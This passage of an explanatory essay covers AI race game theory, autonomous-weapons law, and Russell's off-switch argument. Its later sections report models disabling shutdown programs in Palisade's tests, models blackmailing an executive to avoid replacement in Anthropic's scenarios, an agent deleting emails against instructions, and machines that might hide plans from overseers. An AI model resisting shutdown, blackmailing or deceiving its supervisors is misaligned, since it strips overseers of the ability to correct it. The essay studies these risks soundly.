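Between 2015 and 2023, the feared outcome of the race changed more than any other part of the argument. The 2015 signers worried that too many people would control working weapons. In 2023 FLI worried that nobody, including the company that won, would control the most powerful systems. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) treats the military and corporate races as one problem, in which nations and companies feel they must build quickly to survive. The pressure is similar, but a race to superintelligence might end in disaster even for the winner, who in a weapons race would get a useful weapon.

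### Two kinds of race in numbers

Game theory, the mathematical study of strategic decisions, makes this difference easier to see. Suppose countries A and B must each decide whether to build a technology or hold back. The table shows the value of each outcome to A, with higher numbers better. The same numbers apply to B with the roles reversed.

| What the countries do | Value to A in a prisoner's dilemma | Value to A in an assurance game |
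|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| A builds, B holds back | 12 | 2 |
| A holds back, B builds | 0 | 0 |
| Both build | 1 | 1 |

The payoffs in the assurance game come from *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025), which calls the game a trust dilemma. The prisoner's dilemma uses the same payoffs, except that the value of building alone is 12, an invented number.

In the prisoner's dilemma, country A does better by building whether or not country B does. A gets 12 points instead of 10 if B holds back, and 1 instead of 0 if B builds. B reasons in the same way, so both build and get 1 point each when they could have had 10 each. A promise to hold back doesn't help without enforcement, because each country would gain by breaking it. If sanctions took 3 points from a country that broke its promise, for example, building alone would be worth only 9, and neither country would want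 to do it.

In the assurance game, A prefers to hold back if B does, because that gives it 10 instead of 2. It builds only if it expects B to build. The outcome is therefore stable if both hold back, but also if both build, so two countries that distrust each other can end up in a race that neither wants.

A does not need complete trust in B to hold back. If *p* is the probability that B holds back, holding back is worth 10*p* to A on average, and building is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is more than one in nine, about 11 percent. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be far from perfect and still work. But this depends heavily on the payoff from building alone. If that were 9 instead of 2, A would have to be more than 50 percent sure that B would hold back.

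The argument about autonomous weapons resembles the prisoner's dilemma. The 2015 signers did not claim that the weapons would fail the first army to have them. A general could agree with the signers about how the race would end and still want the weapons, because they would give the army an advantage until others copied them and the harm followed.

Russell warned that cheap autonomous weapons would endanger the major powers too, in effect trying to reduce the advantage each would expect from building them alone. But in November 2026 the United States and Russia still opposed a mandate to negotiate a treaty. As long as generals expect that advantage, they have reason to want inspections and penalties as well as promises.

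### FLI's claim that nobody wins

FLI expected people to object that a pause would let other countries catch up, and gave two replies in its answers to common questions. It said that nobody "wins" by developing extremely powerful, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable AI, which implies that a lead is not worth having. It also said that six months was too short for anyone to catch up, which means the leader would keep its lead, but assumes that the lead is valuable.

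If the first reply is right, building alone is worth less than 10, and the prisoner's dilemma becomes an assurance game. Future of Life Institute (FLI) staff also thought that the laboratories would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure. Such a commitment is a sensible way out of an assurance game, but FLI did not rely on it entirely and also wanted governments to be ready to step in.

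The claim depends on the belief that a company or country that builds such a system may well lose control of it, with terrible results for itself and others. The worse those results would be, the less likely they need to be to justify holding back. Suppose that building alone is still worth 12 if A keeps control. If losing control is worth 0, no worse than being left behind, A should hold back only if it puts the chance of losing control above one in six. If losing control is worth −100, a chance of just under 2 percent is enough. Two officials who agree about the odds could therefore still disagree about whether to race, because one considers extinction no worse than defeat and the other considers it far worse.

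The researcher Katja Grace made the same point with a story in *AI as a Trojan horse race* (2026). Several cities hurry to pull wooden horses through their gates before their enemies do the same. Each horse may hold treasure or enemy soldiers. The cities are racing, but this doesn't show that racing is in their interest. Seeing other cities haul in horses gives a citizen no reason to want the biggest one.

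### How bad losing control would have to be

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) presents a formal version of FLI's claim. Anthony Aguirre and Risto Uuk of FLI are among its seven authors, so the paper comes partly from the campaign itself. In its model, two states compete to develop superintelligence, and each either races or pauses to make its system safe. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control, a rough estimate based on surveys of AI researchers. A state that pauses and still wins has no such risk.

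Winning safely is worth 1, and losing control costs both states *C*. A *C* of 5 means that losing control is five times as bad as winning is good. For two equally capable states, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues give these minimum values of *C*:

| Assumptions | To pause if the rival pauses | To pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything, little uncertainty about the technology | 1.6 | 8.9 |
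| Winner takes everything, more uncertainty | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser still gets 0.3, little uncertainty | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if *C* is below 1.6. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in an assurance game, and above 8.9 each pauses whatever the other does. The thresholds fall when neither state is sure that sprinting would win the race, or when losing is less bad. Someone who considers human extinction hundreds of times as bad as winning is good would pause in every row.

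The model makes pausing look more attractive than a long moratorium would be, because one state still wins and gets a perfectly safe superintelligence when both pause. A real moratorium might last for decades, or end without anyone knowing how to make the technology safe. Roussel and colleagues also assume that both states assign the same value to *C*, and suggest that later work could consider states with different beliefs.

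They argue that governments increasingly recognise how damaging a loss of control would be, and cite the pause letter, the extinction statement, opinion polls and the 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries signed a declaration. The letter and the statement come from campaigners and are poor evidence of what governments think. The summit is better evidence, but signing a declaration demands much less of a government than giving up a lead in AI.

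### Whether rivals would stop

Critics of a moratorium say that China would continue development. Roussel and colleagues report that the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, made this objection after FLI's 2025 statement on superintelligence. It noted that Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had announced a plan for superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. It argued that a moratorium in only one country would "hand an enormous advantage to China".

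This is a good argument against stopping alone, and in an assurance game, too, each side should build if the other is building. It is a weaker argument against an agreement. Katzke and Futerman think a project would be hard to keep secret because it would need enormous data centres that other countries could observe from outside. They think whistleblowers, auditors and controls built into chips could add further checks. They admit that detection would become harder if developers could spread the work over many sites or use far fewer chips.

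*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) predicts that better algorithms will eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware. There would then be many more rivals, and the least cautious could decide the outcome for everyone. If each of 20 rivals independently had a 90 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all of them would do so is only about 12 percent. Trust between two governments might therefore delay the danger, but it could not provide permanent safety.

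The model of Roussel and colleagues also includes a case in which the leader would pause but the trailing state would not. Suppose the winner takes everything, there is little uncertainty about the technology, and the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both acted alike. The leader pauses, whatever its rival does, once *C* reaches about 1.4, but the trailing state keeps racing until *C* reaches about 3.6. It has little to lose by gambling, since it would probably be beaten anyway. So if the United States led and became frightened first, its fear would not be enough to make its rival pause. The economics writer Noah Smith made this point bluntly in September 2026, writing in the subtitle of *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* that "we need to make CHINA properly scared" (Smith 2026).

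### Whether the leader would keep control

FLI's claim won't deter a front-runner that is confident it can control what it builds, and even a worried one may go ahead. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10 percent chance of losing control and endangering humanity. If it stops, it expects a 20 percent chance that China will build the system instead. If American leaders consider Chinese military dominance as bad as extinction, they will choose the 10 percent risk.

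Some American politicians talk as if they held a similar view. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026 that if China pulled ahead in AI, "then nothing else matters" (quoted in Elgan, 2026, *Let's compete with China on AI social impact*). His fear corresponds to the 0 in the payoff table that a country gets for holding back while its rival builds. That payoff is the same in both games, so his fear is compatible with an agreement. President Trump's remark that month that "whoever wins AI wins" is not compatible with one, because it means that building alone is worth having.

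In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful argument for racing. He thought a country with a comfortable lead could use part of it to work on safety, and then negotiate international rules from a position of strength. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumed China would neither attack first nor refuse the rules, and that he also assumed Washington would choose to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration would, as it wants global dominance in AI and has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would do what people intend.

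Katzke and Futerman reply that a country can gain a decisive military advantage from AI only if its systems improve extremely fast, because otherwise rivals could catch up. But such rapid improvement leaves very little time to work out how to control the result. People who expect the greatest advantage should therefore be the least confident of keeping it. In *The Race to What?*, the debate coach Stefan Bauschard (2026) used a similar argument against Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who had warned of the dangers of a Chinese lead. Bauschard agreed that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but asked why the country would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

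This reply does not apply to a leader who expects slower progress and therefore more time to solve the problem of control. But slower progress also makes being first less valuable. A commentator for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, doubts that being first would give anyone a decisive advantage, citing China's record in technology. If that is right, falling behind for a while is less dangerous, and the case for racing is weaker.

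### Whether talk of a race makes one more likely

In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge warned that describing AI development as a race could itself do harm. They distinguished the risks of this language from those of an actual race, such as neglect of safety and a greater chance of conflict, and looked for other descriptions that would encourage cooperation. CNAS's *Killer Apps* (2019) likewise argued that the story of an "AI arms race" misjudges the danger and adds to it.

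This is a serious objection in an assurance game, because each side acts on what it expects the other to do. If officials keep hearing that China is racing, they will think Chinese restraint less likely, and once it seems unlikely enough, building becomes the rational choice. Describing the situation as a race can therefore cause one. This doesn't happen in the prisoner's dilemma, because both sides build regardless of what they expect.

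Politicians have also used the race as a reason not to regulate. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation", without European-style rules for developers. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that officials and AI companies use talk of a race strategically, and that it weakens both American regulation and international agreements.

The two letters are open to this criticism, though less so than Cruz is. Their signers described a race because they wanted to stop it, and neither letter names China. But a reader can agree that there is a race and still reject the letters' proposals for stopping it. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) makes a related argument that people should take a warning from Anthropic seriously but not use it as a pretext for escalating the rivalry with Beijing.

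Ó hÉigeartaigh was among the prominent signers of the pause letter, five years after he criticised talk of an AI race. These positions are compatible, because he had also warned about the effects of a real race, and by 2023 several laboratories were competing. He remains sceptical that countries are racing. Rendall and colleagues quote his later conclusion that the story of China racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They agree that China does not obviously behave as if it were racing, and they see neither the secrecy nor the strict technology controls of the nuclear arms race. The United States has even allowed sales of some advanced AI chips to China. But they think China might start to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

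### What Russell, Tegmark and Bengio say about racing now

Tegmark has gone furthest in claiming that nobody wins an arms race. In November 2024 a commission advising the US Congress proposed a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to develop AI that matches people at most tasks. In *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), Tegmark called this a "suicide race". In 2025 he told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the "arms race mentality is deeply dangerous" and that the United States and China were both hurrying out of fear of losing their edge. His reason, given in a June 2025 interview reposted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Max Tegmark* (2025), is that people are much closer to knowing how to build such AI than how to control it.

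Russell talks more about companies. At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he said that the chief executives of technology companies were in an "arms race", and that governments were neglecting their duty by letting them "play Russian roulette with every human being on earth" (Fortune, 2026). He also thought the executives understood the danger, according to Business Recorder's *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*. If so, explaining the risk to them again will not stop them. Russell wants world leaders to act together to restrain the companies, whereas in the weapons campaign he had asked governments to restrain themselves.

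Bengio appeals to the self-interest of states. On The New Yorker Radio Hour in 2023, he said that countries might negotiate to avoid catastrophes "where everyone loses", and compared this to the nuclear agreements between the United States and the Soviet Union. His argument, like FLI's, relied on the belief that every country stands to lose. The superintelligence ban he supported in 2025 would last until scientists broadly agree that the technology can be controlled, so it would end when that belief no longer held.

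The heads of rival AI companies called for restraint in September 2026. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, still thought that their competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. The calls fit FLI's guess that companies would welcome a joint pause, but they don't show whether the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because even there both players would rather hold back together than build together. A better test is whether a company slows down once it has good reason to think that the others will.

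There are some signs that the American and Chinese governments share part of the fear. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI, and Bessent said they wanted humans to stay involved in military decisions. Four days before Trump's remarks, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, warned that rapidly improving AI could develop goals of its own and threaten human survival. But *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) notes that the journal did not call for slowing down, and that leaders of Chinese laboratories talk openly about building AI that improves itself.

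## From human control of weapons to loss of control of AI

Campaigners against autonomous weapons and people who warn about advanced AI mean different things by control. The weapons debate is about which decisions people should hand over to machines. An army that uses an autonomous weapon could have kept a person in charge of each attack but chose not to. The later debate, over advanced AI, is about whether people could take back decisions they had handed over. A laboratory that lost control of an advanced AI system would have lost it against its wishes.

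### What meaningful human control requires

Governments can support meaningful human control without giving up much, because the term has no agreed definition. Kerr and colleagues wanted people to keep deciding whether a target is legitimate and whether to use lethal force against it. By this standard, an operator who enters a description of the people to be killed and launches a quadcopter does not have meaningful human control, because software selects each person.

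The British government has a looser version. In Geneva in 2021, it opposed weapons without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement throughout their lifecycle". Engineers who test a weapon's software and an officer who launches it are involved in its lifecycle, even if nobody approves individual attacks.

Russell criticised this position in June 2023 before the House of Lords Artificial Intelligence in Weapons Systems Committee (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). He asked why Britain opposed a treaty against autonomous weapons when it had said it would never use them. He could explain this only by the British definition of autonomy, which covers machines able to understand "higher-level intent". Such machines may never exist, and Britain classes most other self-targeting weapons as automated, so its pledge does not cover them.

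### The moral objection and its cost

Ian Kerr considered it wrong in itself to let machines decide who lives. In a comment published with the Canadian letter, he objected to this "no matter which side builds or uses them" and said that effectiveness alone could never justify it. If he was right, even a perfectly accurate autonomous weapon would cross the letter's "clear moral line".

Supporters of the weapons answer that machines might kill fewer civilians. Soldiers sometimes shoot out of fear, exhaustion or revenge, which machines don't feel. If soldiers would kill ten civilians in an operation and autonomous weapons would kill four, anyone who accepts Kerr's argument has to choose the soldiers, even though six more civilians would die.

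Kerr's supporters could say that a soldier may also show mercy, or refuse an order, when the rules would permit a killing. But this is a claim about how many people will die, and evidence could refute it. Without that claim, the objection rests on the belief that nobody should be killed unless a person has decided to kill them, which casualty figures cannot prove or disprove.

Moral objections have some standing in law. Under the Martens Clause of international humanitarian law, basic humanity and "the dictates of the public conscience" still protect people where no specific rule applies. Lawyers disagree about whether the clause can forbid a weapon by itself. As evidence of the public conscience, campaigners can point to a poll that Russell cites, in which 61 percent of adults across 28 countries favoured a ban. He also quotes the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who in 2019 called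 machines with the power to take lives without human involvement "morally repugnant".

Russell avoided relying on this argument. He told the Lords that autonomous weapons were a matter of common sense rather than ethics, and that nobody needs a lofty principle to see why supermarkets should not sell nuclear weapons.

### Distinction, proportionality and accountability

International humanitarian law requires attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters, to avoid civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage they expect, and to use force only where military necessity justifies it. In a 2013 report to the United Nations, Christof Heyns warned that autonomous weapons might fail to distinguish civilians from fighters.

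Russell told the Lords that distinction is the easiest of the three to test, because developers already test whether software can tell one kind of object from another. However, good results in a laboratory may not hold on a battlefield, where the enemy is trying to fool the software. Researchers have altered a picture of a school bus almost invisibly so that an algorithm classifies it as an ostrich. They have also put faint markings on a plastic turtle so that an algorithm classifies it as a rifle. An army that obtained a weapon's recognition software could print patterns on its tanks to hide them from the software, or on lampposts to make it classify them as tanks.

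This weakens the claim that machines would spare civilians, since a weapon's average error rate in tests is a poor guide to how it will perform against deliberate deception. But camouflage and decoys fool soldiers too, so it doesn't refute the claim.

Proportionality is harder to test. Whether ten civilian deaths are excessive depends on what an attack would achieve, which depends on the rest of the war. Russell thought it would be very difficult to build a system that could judge this reliably, or even to devise laboratory tests for it. He suggested large, realistic simulations in which a team tries to create situations the system will misjudge. A commander could avoid some of the difficulty by making the judgement before launch and limiting the weapon to a small area and a short time. But the longer the weapon flies, the more the situation may change.

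Russell's example of a breach of military necessity is the reported attack by Turkish-made Kargu drones on retreating fighters in Libya. It is a fairly weak example, because fighters who retreat without surrendering are usually still lawful targets, and Turkey denies that the drone was ever autonomous. When Russell raised the subject in Geneva in May 2023, the Turkish ambassador accused the international community of slander. Russell had kept a copy of the original advertisements from 2017, in which the manufacturer claimed the drone could attack people autonomously using face recognition. The advertisements don't show how anyone used the drone in Libya.

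Campaigners also warn of an "accountability gap", in which an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity and no person is guilty. Supporters of these weapons reply that the law already covers people who intend a crime or are criminally negligent, and that this can include whoever launches the weapon.

In the Lords, Lord Hamilton raised a drone attack on a wedding in Afghanistan that had led to no prosecutions. Russell assumed the commander had made an honest mistake. He thought the law would treat launching an autonomous weapon differently if its users knew it could not tell civilians from soldiers, because they would have deliberately launched an indiscriminate weapon.

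This answer works for unreliable weapons, but if a commander launches a thoroughly tested weapon and it attacks a wedding, the commander neither intended the deaths nor was negligent. The gap in responsibility would therefore widen as the weapons improve. The Afghan case also shows that even when a human makes the decision, there may be no trial.

### Practical objections

Russell lists two practical objections that military planners already take seriously. An enemy could hack the software and turn the weapons against their owners after a war starts, or a false alarm could trigger real, automated retaliation.

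Russell is also sceptical of the practical benefits. He told the Lords that the weapons keep soldiers out of harm's way, as supporters often say, only if the other side has none. He also said that the greater precision meant to spare civilians "remains to be seen", and that drones with human pilots had caused far more unintended harm than people had previously understood. Supporters could cite that harm too, since it shows how badly people can choose targets, but it is weak evidence about whether machines would do better.

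### Chess programs and Skynet

These objections apply even if a machine never works against the people who own it. In Geneva, Russell compared an autonomous weapon to a chess program to show diplomats that autonomy involves "no evil intent, no self-awareness". Saying that a malicious Skynet was not a real problem served the same purpose.

He also had a legal reason to insist on this. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) complained that the German government's definition of an autonomous weapon required the ability to develop self-awareness. No existing weapon has that ability, so a ban using this definition would not have applied to any of them.

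The same chess program helps to show why a machine could be dangerous without malice. It pursues a goal, finds moves its programmers never thought of, and beats them without disliking them. It is harmless because its makers wanted it to win and because it cannot affect anything beyond the board. A machine with a mistaken goal and the ability to act in the wider world lacks both protections.

An armed quadcopter acts in the wider world, but it cannot plan to stop its owner from switching it off. Russell wrote in the book that the risk to humanity's existence "does not come primarily from simple-minded killer robots". His case against the weapons therefore did little to show how people might lose control. He needed a separate argument that a capable machine, even one with no feelings about people, would have a reason to resist them.

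### How a wrong objective leads to resistance

The argument begins with what Russell calls the standard model of AI, in which people give a machine a fixed objective and the machine finds a way to achieve it. He compares this to the story of King Midas, who asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and found that this included his food and his family. The mathematician Norbert Wiener had identified the problem by 1960, which is that people cannot state their purposes completely and correctly.

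Most of the trouble comes from what the objective leaves out. Russell imagines telling a self-driving car to reach the airport as fast as possible. Taken literally, this makes the car drive at 180 miles an hour. If the passenger adds the speed limit, the car accelerates and brakes violently and swerves through traffic to stay at that limit. The machine treats anything missing from its objective as worthless, so it will sacrifice any amount of comfort or safety for a slightly faster journey.

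Engineers can use simulators and test drives to find such mistakes in a car's instructions. In another of Russell's examples, a far more capable machine is told to make the oceans less acidic. It develops a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Nobody can do a trial run of a global intervention like this and then correct the instructions.

Russell argues, as the research priorities paper does, that almost any task gives a machine a reason to prevent people from switching it off. As he puts it in the book, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". The machine doesn't need an instinct for survival, because it has to stay on to complete its task.

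The logician Moshe Vardi proposed a rule forbidding the machine to touch the switch. Russell replied that the machine might obey the rule but surround the switch with a moat full of piranhas. He compares such rules to tax law, in which people who are intelligent and motivated enough keep finding loopholes.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that any program clever enough to subvert human society would understand that it was causing people problems. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell accepts that it might well understand this, but argues that knowing about the problems would give it no reason to stop unless its objective included avoiding them.

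These examples are invented, so they show that such failures are possible but not how likely they are. Russell's main real example is social media. He argues that algorithms built to maximise clicks learn to change people's preferences, because people with extreme views are more predictable. In *Human Compatible* he listed the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. In a later paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he wrote only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation and extremism. The later wording is easier to defend, since many other things have divided voters.

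### The off-switch game

Russell's proposed solution is to build machines whose only objective is to satisfy human preferences. Such a machine would know that it starts out unsure what those preferences are, and it would learn about them from how people behave. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell tested the idea with a simple mathematical model in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). The robot in the model can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for a person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

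Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 20 percent chance that it is worth −20. Doing nothing is worth 0. The three choices then have these average values:

- **Act at once:** 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
- **Switch itself off:** 0.
- **Propose the action and wait:** 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

Waiting is worth twice as much as acting because a well-informed person allows the action when it is good and vetoes it when it is bad. The veto prevents an average harm of 4 (0.2 × 20), which accounts for the whole difference. The robot's goal is to benefit that person, so it leaves the switch alone.

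Russell's example in the book is a robot that may book an expensive hotel. The booking could be worth anything from −40 to +60 to the robot's owner, with every value equally likely, so booking at once is worth 10 on average. If the robot asks first, there is a 60 percent chance that the owner will agree, and the bookings she agrees to are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18.

The result depends on the robot treating the person's decision as information. If lightning were equally likely to hit the switch whether the action was good or bad, the robot would learn nothing from the strike and would do at least as well by choosing for itself between acting and switching off.

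### What the game assumes

In the game, the robot shares the person's goals, is unsure what they are, and trusts the person to choose well. But people do not always choose well. For example, Russell and his co-authors write that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues modelled a person who errs mostly when little is at stake. A simpler assumption is that the person has the same chance of vetoing a good action as of allowing a bad one. If that chance is *e*, waiting in the first example is worth 8 − 12*e*. This is more than 4 only if the person makes the wrong choice less than a third of the time. The limit becomes stricter as the robot grows more confident that its action is good:

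| Robot's estimate of the chance that the action is bad | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a person who never errs | Human error rate above which the robot acts at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 4 | 8 | 33 percent |
| 5 percent | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2 percent |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

A robot that is certain its action is good gains nothing by waiting, and it does better to disable the switch if the person might wrongly veto the action. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and human errors, and describes the patterns assumed in the original paper as typically unrealistic. In the more general version, the robot's choice still depends on what it believes and how often people err.

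The main criticism is that the robot's uncertainty may not last. As it observes people, it becomes more confident about what they want and has less reason to wait for their permission. Once it has learned everything it can from them, it learns nothing new from a veto. Critics call this the problem of fully updated deference.

Russell replies that this is harmless if the robot has become certain of the truth, because it will then do what people want anyway. He admits that the robot could also become certain of something false. In his example, a robot assumes from the start that its owner values a paperclip between 25 and 75 cents. If she values it at 12 cents, the robot will eventually become certain that she values it at 25 cents and stop asking her.

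To prevent this, Russell wants the robot never to rule out any preference a person could have. But people care about many things that nobody would think to list. A robot protecting the climate might turn the sky orange because its designers never mentioned the colour of the sky. It would have to notice when its current list of preferences couldn't explain people's choices, and infer that something was missing. In 2019 he knew of no working machine that could do this, though he thought the idea fitted with existing research on machine learning.

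Another difficulty is that the original game assumes the person knows whether the robot's action is good. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that a robot may avoid being switched off even when it is helping a perfectly rational person, because it knows something the person does not. This is troubling because an advanced AI system would often know more than the people supervising it. The robot in this model still aims to serve the person's interests, so its decision may be right, but observers could not tell it apart from a robot with the wrong objective.

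### Whether engineers would leave out the safeguards

Yann LeCun, who thinks the fear of an AI takeover is ridiculous, debated this argument with Russell online in 2019. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces the exchange. Russell described a tiny model in which a robot is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A person might switch the robot off, and the robot has a button that disables the person. The best plan for getting the coffee includes pressing the button. *Fetch The Coffee!* quotes Russell calling this "a simple mathematical observation".

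LeCun did not dispute the mathematics. He replied that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards, and that people could add more when they noticed unexpected behaviour. This is the most important objection to Russell's argument, because engineers already improve aircraft, cars and software in this way.

Russell's point about loopholes answers the first half of LeCun's argument. The second half is weak because a machine with a fixed objective will do worse at that objective if someone changes it, so it has the same reason to prevent the change as to protect its off switch. LeCun's method should work while machines are weaker than their makers, who can find and correct mistakes early. The disagreement is about whether engineers will have found the serious mistakes before a machine can stop them from correcting it.

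Today's language models also complicate Russell's argument, because nobody gives them a single objective such as fetching coffee. Developers train a model to predict text, then adjust it with large numbers of ratings and rewards. Russell told the Lords that this might make the technology impossible to control properly, because developers could only punish bad behaviour repeatedly and hope that the model learned. If so, a language model may have a wrong objective that no one wrote down, or a set of tendencies that do not amount to an objective.

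### What AI models did in 2025 and 2026

In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, a nonprofit in California, tested something close to the coffee example. They gave thirteen models a series of easy mathematics problems and warned them that the computer would shut down before they had finished. Several models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes disabled the shutdown program and carried on. Some did this in up to 97 percent of runs even when explicitly told not to interfere. Other models rarely or never interfered.

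Two researchers at Google DeepMind, Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, suspected that the instructions in Palisade's early tests were ambiguous, because Palisade had also told the models to finish the problems. When the two researchers specified that allowing the shutdown took priority, the OpenAI models they tested complied. Palisade then tried clearer wording, which reduced resistance to shutdown but did not eliminate it in every model. The experiments support Russell's claim that a machine may resist being switched off without any built-in survival instinct. They don't show whether the models worked out that a shutdown would stop them from finishing or had learned in training to get past obstacles.

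Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies in *Agentic Misalignment* (2025). In one invented scenario, a model managing a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Many models threatened to expose the affair. Direct instructions not to do this made blackmail less common but did not prevent it. Anthropic had deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid being replaced, so the high rates of blackmail are a poor estimate of how often it would happen in ordinary use.

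A less dramatic incident happened outside the laboratory in February 2026. Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which of her emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. It began deleting them anyway. She sent messages from her phone telling it to stop, but it continued, and she had to run to the computer to end the process. Her inbox was so large that the agent had condensed its record of the conversation and lost her instruction to wait for approval.

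The agent had lost track of what she wanted rather than resisted her, and she regained control as soon as she reached the machine. But the off switch worked only because she got to it before the agent finished, which would have been harder with a system running on many computers at once.

In the same month, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, led by Bengio, judged that AI systems still lacked the abilities to escape human control altogether, though they were improving in relevant ways. It also warned that models were getting better at recognising tests. A model that behaves well in a test might therefore behave differently in use. The experiments and Yue's deleted emails are good evidence that models sometimes act against clear instructions, but weaker evidence for the rest of Russell's argument, in which a machine is capable enough to keep people from ever correcting it.

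### When a weapon starts a fight that nobody ordered

Suppose two countries guard a border with autonomous weapons that return fire when attacked. A faulty sensor registers an attack, one side's weapons fire, the other side's return fire, and dozens of people die before either commander understands what is happening. Russell mentioned this kind of accidental escalation among the practical objections. It isn't misuse, because nobody intended to start a fight.

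It isn't quite loss of control in Russell's sense either. Both commanders wanted their weapons to return fire, so the weapons had the intended goal, but they acted on false information and events moved too fast for people to stop them. With another hour, the commanders could have switched the weapons off, whereas a capable machine with a wrong objective might use that hour to make itself harder to switch off.

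The remedies differ too. A person who had to approve each shot might notice that the attack was not real. Bengio gave a similar example in a 2023 interview with The New Yorker Radio Hour. He recalled a Russian officer who refused to press a button because he thought a nuclear warning was a false alarm. The officer was probably Stanislav Petrov, who was on duty in 1983 when Soviet satellites appeared to detect American missiles. Petrov had no launch button. His job was to pass warnings to his superiors, and he told them that this one was false. The story still supports human control of weapons, because an automatic system might have passed the warning on as real.

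Requiring a person's approval offers less protection if the machine can mislead that person. In the off-switch game, the person's veto is valuable because she knows what the robot is about to do. A machine trying to avoid a veto would have a reason to hide its plans from her.

### Why arming AI makes losing control worse

In the same interview, Bengio said that something really catastrophic becomes more likely if AI systems can act autonomously and also have weapons. Weapons can add to the risk even if they don't make a system more likely to escape control, because an armed system that escaped could kill people at once, whereas an unarmed one would first have to find a way to hurt them.

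Russell made a related point in *Human Compatible*. He did not regard simple killer robots as the main threat to humanity, but he thought a superintelligent machine in conflict with people could take control of the robots and use them as its physical extensions. Military planners worry that an enemy army could hack such weapons, and a superintelligent machine could do the same.

Whether an army has already connected AI systems to weapons matters a great deal for the systems that come before superintelligence, which might be able to disobey an instruction but not to set up a factory. Someone who fears superintelligence might answer that keeping weapons away from it is pointless, because it could build or steal its own. This may be true of an extremely capable system, but it is much less true of the earlier ones.

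Russell told the Lords that one way to stop armies from making piloted drones autonomous is to leave a physical gap between a drone's computer and the circuit that fires its weapon. Although he proposed the gap for that purpose, it would also limit an AI system that broke into the drone. The system could fly the drone, but it would still need to persuade or deceive the human pilot to fire the weapon.

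## From banning a weapon to pausing research

A ban on autonomous weapons would leave almost all AI research alone, but the pause that the Future of Life Institute (FLI) proposed in March 2023 would have stopped the leading laboratories from doing their main work. Campaigners therefore had to give researchers a different reason to support the pause and find a new way to say where the danger begins.

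### What the signers asked for

In July 2015 the signers asked for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". Under that wording, an army could keep a weapon that selects its own targets if a person still had enough control over it. Only states can ban a weapon, but in the text on the Future of Life Institute's website the signers didn't name any states or treaty, or mention inspections.

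The signers of the Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* (2018) made a promise about their own conduct because, they wrote, there were no laws against the weapons yet. The Future of Life Institute (2018) presented the pledge as the first "concrete action" by AI leaders after years of voicing concern. But nobody monitors the signers, and the pledge does not define what it means to "support" a weapon's development. A researcher who publishes a better way to recognise people in video might help an arms manufacturer without knowing it.

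Google DeepMind signed the pledge as an organisation. In 2026, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*, Google was reportedly negotiating to accept a military arrangement that Anthropic had rejected. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Negotiating does not breach the pledge, but there is no procedure for deciding what would.

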